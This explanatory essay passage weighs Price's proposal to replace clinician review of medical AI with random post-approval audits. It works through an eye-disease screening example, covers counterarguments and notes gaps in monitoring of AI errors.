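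Suppose 50 of 1,000 people in a remote district have a treatable eye disease, and a visiting specialist can see 200 people. If the specialist chooses them at random and makes no mistakes, they will find about ten cases. Suppose instead that an AI screens all 1,000 first, and flags 40 of the 50 people with the disease and 38 of the 950 without it. The specialist can see all 78 and find 40 cases, four times as many, and still have 122 appointments left.

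The AI misses the other ten people, and nobody checks most of those it clears. The specialist could use the spare appointments to examine 122 of the cleared people at random, but would find only about one of the ten. These checks would directly save few people's sight, but combined across several districts, they would show how often the AI misses the disease.

Price's long-term proposal is similar. According to The Regulatory Review, he wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and medical organisations to test AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, because that is how it would be used in places with few experts. After approval, experts would audit random samples. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* also favours audits over having a person review every chest X-ray, and says that the company Skin Analytics has shown that clinicians can rely directly on an AI's output. Hardian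 Health is a consultancy for companies with medical AI products, so it has a commercial interest in this approach.

Supporters of the four conditions could answer that an audit comes too late for the patient whose diagnosis was wrong. A doctor in the room may have information the AI lacks, such as whether the patient has a cough. Price accepts that clinicians will stay in the loop in many settings for a long time, and wants hospitals to tell them exactly what their job is. Checking a result's accuracy and explaining it kindly to a patient are different tasks, and a doctor may have time for only one.

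Price can reply that the hospitals best able to meet the four conditions are often those whose patients already have good access to specialists. For someone who would otherwise get no diagnosis, an AI with a known error rate may be better than a safeguard that isn't carried out in practice. The argument is much weaker where a competent doctor is available and has time to add information, or where a wrong output could do serious harm before an audit finds it.

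His proposal also depends on better monitoring than medicine has now. Price (2026) says in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that AI errors often go unnoticed, and that regular reporting does not cover problems such as worse performance for particular groups. The Regulatory Review reports that fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 came with information on the racial make-up of their data. Without such information, a hospital cannot tell whether the developer tested a system on patients like its own, and would have to audit the system on enough of its own patients to find out how well it works for them.
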